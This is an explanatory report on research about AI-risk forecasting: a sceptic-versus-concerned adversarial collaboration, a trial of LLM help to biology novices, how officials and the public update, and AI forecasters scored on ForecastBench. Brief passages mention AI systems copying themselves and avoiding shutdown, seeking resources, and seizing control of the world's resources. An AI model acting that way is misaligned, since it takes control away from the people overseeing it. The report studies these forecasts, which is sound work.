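Some readers thought the tournament had not tested argument fairly. One participant recalled that team discussion had tailed off, and another had not noticed anyone with much expertise in machine learning. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that even a smart person could absorb the case for worrying about AI in a couple of months of debate that also covered a dozen other questions.

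In April and May 2023 Rosenberg and colleagues ran a smaller and more intensive study, partly to test these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents learn to state each other's views fairly and try to agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. Eleven of the 22 participants were "sceptics" (nine superforecasters and two experts) who had put the chance of extinction by AI below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" group, were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and the organisers expected them to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, suggested some of the concerned participants.

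The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The organisers defined this as human extinction, or a collapse that for at least a million years kept either the world's annual output below $1 trillion or its population below one million.

The participants debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the pair summarised each other's position and looked for events that might change their minds. The sceptics read a series of essays on the case for concern, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts, including one from DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

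| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

The concerned group's median forecast began at 250 times the sceptics' and ended at about 170 times. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. The sceptics' median rose but their mean fell, so they did not move as a group in either direction.

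The debate caused little of even this small convergence. OpenAI had released its GPT-4 model just before the study began, and governments and the public were starting to react. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts cited that reaction. Of the other three, one had reconsidered how often other species died out after humans appeared, one had moved some probability from catastrophe to a takeover by AI, and one gave no reason.

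All 22 participants took part in the debates, so there was no comparison group of similar people who only followed the news during the same eight weeks. The tournament has the same weakness, since all its forecasters went through the stages of deliberation. The members of the public provided a comparison for accuracy, but not for the effect of debate. Neither study can therefore establish how much argument changed anyone's forecast, and the news could have offset an effect of the debate.

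Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. In a survey at the end, each side summarised the other's best arguments, and the summaries mostly matched what the other side had written. Both sides listed, for example, the sceptics' points that killing everyone is hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. But the sceptics' summary left out the first claim on the concerned group's own list, that *survival* requires many things to go right. That omission may matter because the two sides disagreed about which outcome, survival or extinction, needs special explanation.

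### How the participants ranked cruxes

Much of the project went into finding cruxes, which are questions that will be settled soon and whose answers would change someone's view of the larger question. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the most promising into precise questions, nearly all to be settled by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes on each. They then spent about an hour on each of four questions.

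For each possible crux C, participants gave the probability that it would happen and their forecast of the catastrophe U if it did. The organisers worked out the remaining number, the forecast if C did *not* happen, from the rule that the possible future forecasts must average to the present one:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + (1 − P(C)) × P(U | not C)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. The participant finds a reassuring event with a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the forecast falls to 6.2%, and if it does not, the forecast rises to 29.7%. These average to the original forecast:

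0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 1.24% + 23.76% = 25%

The average change is zero, because anyone who expected evidence to lower their forecast on average should lower it now. The forecast falls by 18.8 points with probability 0.2 or rises by 4.7 points with probability 0.8, so the average size of the change, ignoring its direction, is 0.2 × 18.8 + 0.8 × 4.7, or about 7.5 percentage points.

Percentage points were not the measure that Rosenberg and colleagues used to rank the questions. They think a change from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%, so they used logarithms. Their published values for value of information (VOI), the amount that an answer is expected to change someone's forecast, match this formula:

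VOI = P(C) × D(P(U | C), P(U)) + (1 − P(C)) × D(P(U | not C), P(U))

where D(q, p) = q × log₁₀(q/p) + (1 − q) × log₁₀((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is how much a person who now believes q expects their logarithmic score to improve if they replace their old forecast p with q. In the example, D is about 0.054 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it doesn't. Weighting these by the probabilities of the two outcomes, 0.2 and 0.8, gives a value of information of about 0.013. Learning for certain whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.244 to the same person, so learning how the crux resolves is worth about 5% as much.

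That was roughly the value of the best question for a typical concerned participant. For a typical sceptic, the best question was worth nearly 10% of a perfect answer, though a perfect answer is worth far less to someone who is already almost sure. Both figures may be too high, because they come from picking each person's most informative question out of more than thirty, mostly answered in ten minutes, and a careless answer can look informative. The best single question for a whole group had a median value of 2.4% of the maximum for the concerned and 1.2% for the sceptics.

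The table shows some of the questions. Each figure is a group median, so figures in the same row can come from different people.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned: chance it happens | Concerned: forecast if it does | Sceptics: chance it happens | Sceptics: forecast if it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named AI safety researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.10% |
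| The median superforecaster puts extinction by AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.20% |
| Most careful thinkers accept a theoretical solution to AI alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.10% |

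The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. If safety researchers changed their minds, the concerned group would change their views a lot, but most sceptics would not change theirs at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants took a change of mind by people they trust as a sign of important new evidence than that they were simply deferring to them.

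Some topics that are common in policy debates were nearly worthless as cruxes. The median participant on each side would learn nothing from faster US growth, mandatory testing of AI systems before release, or AI becoming a partisan issue, so these events would not settle the larger argument.

### Why the best shared crux would close so little of the gap

Because a question can be informative to both sides without bringing them closer to agreement, Rosenberg and colleagues also estimated how much each answer would reduce the disagreement within each of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The best question by this measure was whether METR or a similar body will conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can copy themselves autonomously, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. METR, called ARC Evals at the time of the study, tests AI systems for dangerous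 abilities.

They illustrate the result with the pair in the middle of the ranking, under the aliases Blake and Yael.

| | Chance that evaluators find these abilities | Forecast of catastrophe now | Forecast if they do | Forecast if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blake (sceptic) | 15% | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael (concerned) | 31.5% | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |

Yael and Blake are 22.7 points apart. If the evaluators find the abilities, the gap grows to 30.3 points, because Yael becomes much more worried and Blake hardly changes. If they don't, it shrinks to 19.2 points. Rosenberg and colleagues averaged the log-odds of the two participants' probabilities for the finding, which gives a combined probability of 22%. Weighting the two gaps by that probability gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On their logarithmic measure of disagreement, the reduction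 is 5.35%.

The reduction is small because each participant already expects the other to turn out wrong. The expected gap after 2030 is still 22.7 points under Yael's probabilities and 20.9 under Blake's. Blake's figure is lower because Blake is more confident that the evaluators will find nothing and that Yael will then become less worried. The reduction comes entirely from the difference between their expectations about the test, which is not very large.

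In principle, a crux could resolve far more of a disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues imagine Alice, who puts the chance of extinction at 1%, and Bob, who puts it at 40%. Both think extinction is very likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and very unlikely otherwise, so they disagree only about whether that growth will happen. Once they find out, they will have almost nothing left to disagree about. Blake and Yael differ mainly about what the event would mean, so learning that it has happened would not settle their disagreement.

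Even participants in the same camp disagreed about what events would mean. Some concerned participants would become less worried if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, because the discovery would show that evaluations work and might prompt governments to act. All 22 participants also considered how the risk of catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070. Ten said the risk would rise, eight said it would fall, and four said it would stay the same.

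Some answers to forecasting questions would increase disagreement about AI risk. Riley, a concerned participant, put the risk at 30%, while Claire, a sceptic, put it at one in a billion. Both thought the named safety researchers would probably not halve their estimates. In that case, Riley's forecast would rise to 33.8% and Claire's would not change. Rosenberg and colleagues expect this question to widen the pair's disagreement by about 10%.

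A sceptic's low forecast also limits how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% cannot consistently believe there is more than a one-in-ten chance that new evidence will take them to 1%, because that alone would imply a forecast above 0.1%. So the low value of information for the sceptics partly follows from how low their forecasts were. However, in the unlikely case that evaluators found the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would go from 0.1% to 1%, and the concerned median would be 25 times the sceptical one instead of 250 times.

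### Why the two sides stayed apart

Rosenberg and colleagues suspect that the disagreement reflects differences in worldview that go well beyond AI. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned from the history of other species, many of which died out after humans arrived. The concerned were also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously.

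David Mathers, a forecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (2024). He questioned whether the concerned group's trust in long theoretical arguments reflects a difference in worldview. It does if they trust such arguments in general, but if they trust them only about AI, they may be making an exception for an idea they are attached to. Ted Sanders, one of the sceptics, suggested more charitably that people who predict a break with history need a theory of why it will happen, while people who predict continuity can point to the record. Researchers can't tell which account is right by studying one topic, but they could test both by having the same people debate an unrelated subject.

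Another possible explanation, supported by some evidence, is that the questions were poorly chosen. Both sides thought it mattered whether AI systems with different aims would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and protection from being switched off. Yet a question about whether researchers would publish four demonstrations of this tendency had no value to the median participant on either side. One participant in the concerned group explained that such demonstrations would be easy to produce. Rosenberg later wrote that he wished the team had asked about AI abilities far beyond human level.

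The organisers also asked about each crux separately. Ten unrelated questions that each closed 5% of the remaining gap would together close about 40% of it. Questions about AI abilities probably overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but nobody measured it. Poor questions could therefore explain why the cruxes were weak, but not why persuasion failed, because participants could raise any argument they liked during eight weeks of calls and forum posts.

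Selection is the most serious obstacle to generalising from the study. The organisers chose the sceptics because they were sceptical, and they had already been through one tournament without becoming worried. Alex Lawsen, another participant, argued in the same discussion that failing to convince this group is very different from failing to convince superforecasters picked at random. Mathers replied that the 2022 tournament had drawn on a much broader group of superforecasters, who had not changed their views much either.

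Mathers's reply seems right but incomplete. Selection explains why the gap was so wide at the start and why these people might be stubborn, but little persuasion took place in the tournament either, and its organisers had not picked people for their views on AI. Selection could also have made the groups look more persuadable than they were. When researchers pick people for extreme answers, some of those answers are extreme by chance, and the same people tend to give more moderate ones when asked again. This could account for part of the concerned group's fall from 25% to 20%.

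Other adversarial collaborations suggest that modest changes in belief are normal. Among the scholars surveyed in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% said it was complicated. Opponents in such projects can often run an experiment together and see the result. But the AI study ended years before the evidence its participants had agreed on was due, so its failure to change minds is weak evidence that they would ignore that evidence when it came.

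### Extinction and other bad outcomes

The size of the gap also depends on which outcome people forecast. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected in the comments that the study's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes he expects. He thinks that, typically, AI systems would take control of the world's resources, the economy would grow rapidly, and a fair number of humans would survive without any power over their future. Neither economic output nor population would fall far enough to meet the definition. A forecaster could therefore give the study's outcome a low probability and still expect humans to lose control.

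Rosenberg answered that the team had considered broader definitions but struggled to write one that a judge could apply, and that its concerned advisers had accepted the narrower version. The team had also asked for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median concerned participant said 32% and the median sceptic 1%. The gap in percentage points was larger than for existential catastrophe, but the ratio fell from well over 100 to 32. Some of the original ratio therefore came from the sceptics' belief that killing nearly everyone is hard.

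That check answers only part of the objection, because in several of Greenblatt's scenarios AI takes power without mass killing. The study's closest question to these scenarios was when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answers were 2045 for the concerned and 2450 for the sceptics. But as Greenblatt pointed out and Rosenberg accepted, the question also covers futures in which people willingly hand decisions to AI advisers that serve them well. The answers therefore show a large disagreement about AI's power, but don't measure how much the two groups disagree about harmful takeover.

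The groups came much closer when they considered a wider set of harms over a longer period. The set included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a collapse in human well-being. Over the next thousand years, the median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that AI would cause at least one of these, and the median sceptic gave 30%. They disagreed about when. The concerned put 35% on the period before 2100 and only 4% on all the centuries after it, while the sceptics put 7.6% before 2100, 12% on the following century and 20% on the rest. (Medians for separate periods need not add up to the median for the whole.)

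The difference in timing matters a great deal to an official deciding how urgently to act, but the difference in probabilities may matter less than it appears. One sceptic thought a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance, since both are far too high.

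## How experts, officials and the public respond to evidence about AI risk

The two camps in the 2023 study of AI risk agreed on evidence that might change their minds, but most of it was not due for years. Evidence has come sooner on a narrower danger. Many experts worry that AI systems will give amateurs the skills to make a biological weapon. In 2025 a laboratory trial tested part of this concern, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to predict the result, then to reassess the danger after learning it.

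### The laboratory trial

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half, chosen at random, could use the internet but no large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The rest could also use the leading LLMs of mid-2025, with the filters that normally block dangerous requests switched off. Nobody taught either group the techniques.

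The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed all three, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%).

With so few successes, the trial can't rule out a sizeable effect. The success rate with LLMs was 0.79 times the rate without them, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that if LLMs had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. Other results suggest a modest benefit. People with LLMs got further through most of the procedures, and 69% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others. After seeing the data, the researchers also chose a statistical model that pooled all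 the tasks. It estimated that LLMs multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

Between weeks two and eight, participants who had LLMs came to see them as less helpful, while those without them became more confident that LLMs would have helped. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

### What the forecasters expected

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks, before the results came in. The table shows the median forecasts. The biosecurity experts' median fell between those of the other two groups.

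| | Without LLMs | With LLMs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecasters' estimate of 12% for people without LLMs was consistent with the result, since a group of only 76 people could easily produce five successes at that true rate. Their estimate of 27% for people with LLMs was much too high, because that true rate would almost never produce only four successes among 77 people. The trial's designers had been further off, since they planned for 19% without LLMs and 40% with them.

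Forecasters underestimated AI's benchmark scores (see the previous section), but here they overestimated how much AI would help a beginner with laboratory work. Hong and colleagues suggest that test scores are a poor guide to this kind of help because an expert can spot an LLM's wrong answer and a novice often can't. In the DNA task, for example, the LLMs frequently recommended the wrong materials. An official who judges danger from benchmark scores alone could make the same mistake as the forecasters. The result is also dated, because developers have since replaced the models tested, and the researchers warn against using it to estimate the worst that frontier systems could do.

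Superforecasters came closest to the actual rates and virologists were furthest away, but the evidence for this order is weak. If superforecasters and experts did not differ, chance would produce gaps as large as those observed 73% of the time for the group without LLMs and 24% of the time for the group with them. Parry and colleagues also repeatedly resampled their forecasters and found the same order in more than 75% of the samples, which still leaves a substantial chance that another set of forecasters would finish in a different order.

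The ranking also depends on the question. Virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but their two medians imply that LLMs would raise success by a third, very close to the pooled model's estimate for the core tasks (1.32 times). The superforecasters' medians imply a doubling, so the virologists may have been better guides to what LLMs add. Nearly everyone guessed too high, so forecasters who habitually give low numbers would have done well in this trial. Experts did better than superforecasters on the AI benchmarks, where low expectations were a disadvantage.

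### How the result changed forecasts of an outbreak

Parry and colleagues also asked how likely humans were to cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. They counted an outbreak as major if it killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. The median forecast was 0.3%, and the middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%. The 15 people who had best predicted the trial and related questions gave a median of 0.18%, which is not very different given that range.

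Three months later, after learning the trial's result, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again. Twenty-six lowered their forecast of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If the 35 who changed their forecast had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split this lopsided would happen less than 1% of the time, so the downward shift is unlikely to be due to chance.

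The study's design can't establish that the trial result caused the change in forecasts. Between the two surveys, the forecasters learned the result, saw each other's forecasts and were exposed to three months of news about AI and biology. To separate these influences, the researchers could have randomly divided the forecasters into four groups, shown each group either the result, the other forecasts, both or neither, and then surveyed everyone again on the same date. Changes in the group that saw neither would have shown how much forecasts shifted for other reasons.

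The same problem affects another finding, that forecasts of outbreak risk covered a notably narrower range in the second survey. Parry and colleagues suggest that forecasters agreed more because they had seen the result and each other's predictions. But people tend to move towards a group's view when they can see it, so the range could have narrowed without anyone learning anything about biology. For example, if every forecaster had moved a fifth of the way to the median, the range would have shrunk by a fifth.

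The researchers then asked forecasters how the results of a future trial would change their estimates. If a repeat in 2026 with newer models found that 25% of people with LLMs succeeded and only 5% of those without, the median forecast of the chance of an outbreak would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. Few forecasters expected success rates this high. Their median prediction for people with LLMs was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

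These answers suggest that bad news had a larger effect than good news. Learning that the success rate was 5% rather than the expected 27% lowered the median forecast by a third, while a hypothetical rise from about 5% to 25% would more than double it. This could be a bias, but it could also be sensible, because the forecast was for 2028. If a trial shows that LLMs make novices much more capable, that is lasting evidence of danger, since later models will probably be at least as helpful, whereas a trial that doesn't show this is evidence only about the models tested.

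Nobody will be able to tell from the events of 2028 whether the forecasters were right to lower their estimate from 0.3% to 0.2%. If no such outbreak occurs, the change will have improved their Brier score by only 0.000005. Checking whether forecasters are consistent is more practical. Active Site, the nonprofit organisation behind the trial, wanted them to state in advance how each possible result would change their view of the risk. Researchers can compare such statements with how the same people revise their estimates once a result is known. A large mismatch would mean that the stated change, the actual change or both were wrong.

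### How officials weigh evidence

An official who reads about the laboratory trial has to decide how much weight to give an experiment with nine successes in total. No experiment described here tested how officials make that decision with evidence about AI, but economists have studied it with evidence about other policies.

In *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, Vivalt and Coville (2023) surveyed 400 people at development-bank workshops, at the banks' headquarters and by video call. About a fifth were policymakers, such as programme officers in government agencies, and the rest were aid-agency staff and researchers. Participants assigned probabilities to a range of effects that a programme, such as cash payments to poor families, might have on school enrolment. They then saw the results of two hypothetical studies and estimated the effect again. Vivalt and Coville randomly varied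 whether the results were better or worse than the participant expected, and how wide the confidence intervals were.

This design provides a standard of correctness without anyone knowing the programme's true effect. Given what a person believed before and how precise the new study is, Bayes' rule determines what they should believe afterwards:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (study result − old estimate)

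where k = variance of old belief / (variance of old belief + variance of study result)

Suppose an official expects an effect of 3 percentage points and a study finds 5. If her estimate and the study's have equal variance, k is 0.5 and her new estimate should be 4. If the study's variance is three times hers, k is 0.25 and she should move only to 3.5.

Participants changed their expectations more in response to good news than to bad news, and they gave imprecise studies too much weight. Vivalt and Coville estimate that after six typical studies, someone with these biases would expect an effect of 4.5 points, compared with 4.1 under Bayes' rule, and would be too confident in that figure. Policymakers started with higher expectations than researchers and were more certain of them, although they knew less about the programmes. Vivalt and Coville detected no difference in the biases between professions.

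These findings are weaker than they appear. Only 55% of the measured values of k fell between 0 and 1, where any sensible answer should lie, so many responses were noisy or followed some other logic. When the researchers kept only the sensible values, the extra weight on good news shrank from 0.17 to 0.08 and was no longer statistically significant. Neglect of confidence intervals was significant in one of three analyses. Participants also divided real money between cash transfers, school meals and further research, knowing that one person's choice would take effect. They gave 8 percentage points less to cash transfers when the evidence for that option was imprecise, so they did not ignore precision altogether.

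Vivalt and Coville found that people take better account of a result's precision when they see the sample size rather than an equivalent confidence interval. A briefing on the laboratory trial might therefore do better to report "four of 77 people against five of 76" than "a risk ratio of 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62".

It is harder to predict how the preference for good news would bias an official who deals with AI. One who hopes the technology is safe may make too much of a reassuring trial, while one whose department exists to manage the danger may welcome an alarming result.

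Another experiment, reported in *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers’ Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022), tested aids directly. In it, 191 US federal employees read descriptions of hypothetical programmes and were asked for the highest cost at which each would be worth funding. The programmes varied in how many people they reached, how long the effects lasted, and whether they changed the final outcome or only a step towards it. Multiplying these together gives the total impact in person-years.

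Officials' valuations of programmes rose much more slowly than the programmes' impact. The elasticity was 0.33, which means that officials valued a programme with ten times the impact only about twice as much. Showing them two versions of a programme side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59. Giving them an "impact calculator", which showed the yearly cost per person helped, raised it to 0.53. With either aid, officials valued ten times the impact between three and four times as much.

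Whether these officials judged better depends on how much a programme's value should rise with its impact. Toma and Bell use strict proportion as a benchmark but accept that an official might have other reasons to fund a programme, such as its political appeal. They argue that the improvement was real because the calculator only did arithmetic and added no information. If officials' low sensitivity to impact had simply reflected what they wanted, the calculator should have changed nothing. This argument is convincing for the calculator but less so for the side-by-side display, where the two versions differed in a single feature and officials could easily guess that they were supposed to notice it.

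The calculator would be much harder to build for AI risk. Toma and Bell could state each programme's impact as a fact, but the impact of an AI precaution depends on disputed forecasts. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of the 2028 outbreak by a tenth, and the outbreak would kill 100,000 people. Using the median forecast of 0.3%, the precaution saves 30 lives on average. Using the 25th and 75th percentile forecasts, 0.005% and 1%, it saves 0.5 or 100. A calculator that displayed only the 30 would make the official more sensitive to an estimate that varies by a factor of 200 across the middle half of expert forecasts.

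Some evidence suggests that officials want research and act on it. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2020), a study of 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, found that mayors and other local officials would spend their own money to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they learned them. Toma and Bell, reviewing that work, describe the effects on the municipalities' choice of policies as arguably modest.

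### Informing the public

In March 2026, about 180 people attended a public lecture at Harvard by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for 13 minutes, discussed counterarguments for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, and then took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how likely 89 attendees thought it was, before and after the event, that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies develop it largely unimpeded.

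The average answer rose by only 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Newcomers changed theirs the most. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, which makes the overall change look larger than it was.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
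| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no comparison group, and the speaker helped to write it. People who have just heard a persuasive lecture may give the answer they think the organisers want, even anonymously. About half of those who came, 89 people, completed both surveys. They were not a random sample of the public, because they had chosen to attend a lecture about extinction. Before it began, their median estimate of the risk was about ten times the 5% median from a 2023 survey of AI researchers. A stronger study would randomly assign half the people who signed up to a different lecture that evening and survey both groups again a month later.

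Kestin and Soares see attendees' increased confidence as a sign that the attendees had updated their beliefs rather than become confused. But successful persuasion also raises confidence, whether or not the speaker is right. The newcomers' answers are hard to interpret for a similar reason, because people new to an argument have the most to learn from it but also the fewest objections ready. Newcomers and self-described experts gave similar estimates before the lecture. Afterwards the newcomers' estimates were higher, so they had moved away from those of the people who knew the subject best. This is only weak evidence, because there were just ten experts, two of whom changed their estimates.

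Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI researchers and engineers for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that the least concerned were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% knew no more than the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. Field concludes that anyone explaining AI safety should begin with the basic concepts. That may be good advice, but the survey doesn't show that learning the concepts makes experts worry, because people who already worry are more likely to look them up. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and the people most interested in the topic were probably among them.

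Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from harm that AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. The largest experiments on the public, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), tested this claim on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read either nothing or five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, immediate harms or benefits. They then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, and how serious they would be.

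Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read. The second of the three experiments gave some sign that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms. People who had read about existential risk rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest experiment did not reproduce this, and a rough calculation from its published figures suggests that it rules out a drop of more than about 0.2 points.

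That is good evidence that one danger doesn't distract individual readers from another, at least straight after they read a few headlines, but it is weaker evidence about politics. A person can rate two dangers as serious without taking either less seriously, but parliaments have limited time and regulators have limited budgets. A 2026 review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, accordingly treats the effect on funding and regulators' attention as an open question.

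### When a changed belief is a better one

Hoes and Gilardi tested a claim about how headlines affect people's concerns, so they did not need to know how dangerous AI is. We can likewise learn from the Harvard survey that people's estimates rose, but we would have to know the risk to say that those estimates improved.

Measuring success by how concerned people become avoids this difficulty, but it doesn't show whether their judgement has improved. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who tested messages about AI for campaigners, argue that people engage more with threats to jobs, relationships and mental health than with extinction. Campaigners can use that finding, but a message that exaggerated the threat to jobs might engage people even more.

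Breadth of thought is a more modest goal that researchers can measure. In *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025), people who read and discussed stories about medical AI named a wider variety of possible harms than a comparison group. Their answers were about as varied as if they had been spread evenly over 13 of 17 categories, compared with eight for people who only read the stories and five for the comparison group. Officials deciding which risks to investigate would benefit from a more varied list, but they would still need another method to judge which risks were likely. Vivid stories could make that harder by making improbable harms seem more likely.

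Studies of public events could apply the laboratory trial's standard. Besides asking attendees about extinction, organisers could ask them to predict results due within a few months, such as the outcome of a safety test, and to answer factual questions whose answers the speaker's side and its critics agree on. If a lecture made people more worried and also better at these questions, they would at least have learned something true about AI. Greater worry alone would not show that their judgement had improved.

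## How accurate AI forecasters are

A panel of superforecasters takes weeks to answer a question and costs thousands of dollars, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. An AI forecaster answers in minutes. It consists of one or more LLMs and a scaffold, a program that makes them search for information, reason in steps and combine several answers.

### From question to probability

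Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, describe the system built by Cassi AI, a company that later topped their rankings:

1. The system breaks the question into sub-questions and writes search queries.
2. It searches the web and discards results that are irrelevant or out of date.
3. Several LLMs (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in this version) forecast the answer.
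4. Another LLM analyses their reasoning and produces a final forecast.
5. If the question comes from a prediction market and the final forecast is far from the market price, an LLM reviews the forecast and may adjust it.

The last step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01. A simpler system from xAI tied with Cassi. It gave the Grok model the question, search tools and a programming tool, then averaged eight forecasts. Averaging probably reduces noise, as it does with human forecasts.

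The blogger Scott Alexander, writing in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, asked FutureSearch's commercial system how likely it was that the rate of colds and similar infections in the US would halve by 2040, the aim of a new philanthropic project. The system gave a probability of 7%, citing 212 sources, in a run that took five minutes and cost $8. It started from something like a base rate, 50 years of failed attempts at a vaccine, and then listed other things that would all have to go right. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Their agreement is mildly reassuring, but all three may have relied on the same history, and nobody will know the answer until 2040.

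Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with Preseen, argues that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The essay also reports that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much, and fail to open web pages that a person could read.

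### How ForecastBench scores a forecaster

Testing an AI forecaster on past events can be unreliable, because the LLM may have read about the outcome during training or may find it in a search. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes both kinds of leak. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's test for AI forecasters, avoids them by using events that have not happened yet.

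Each round has 500 questions. Half, called market questions, come from forecasting platforms and prediction markets. An example is whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from records such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts. The two halves count equally toward the overall score.

The human side of the comparison is much smaller. In July 2024, 39 superforecasters answered one round of questions, and ForecastBench uses their median forecast. AI systems have since answered different questions, which may have been easier or harder, so the institute adjusts each score for difficulty. For a market question, it measures difficulty by the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. For N questions with forecasts p, market prices m and outcomes o:

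adjusted score = (1/N) × Σ [(pᵢ − oᵢ)² − (mᵢ − oᵢ)²]

The adjusted score is the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, so a forecaster who matches the market price scores zero and one who beats it has a negative score. On the 57 market questions from 2024 with known outcomes, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 and the market 0.100, which gives the superforecasters an adjusted score of −0.017. An AI system that scored 0.070 on easier questions, where the market scored 0.075, would have a better Brier score than the superforecasters but a worse adjusted score, −0.005.

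### From a clear gap to likely parity

In January 2026, superforecasters led the best AI systems by 0.017 points on the overall adjusted scale. AI systems had improved by about that much in a year, from 0.117 for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, to 0.102 for a preview of xAI's Grok 4.20. Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and projected that AI systems would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from January 2026 to November 2027.

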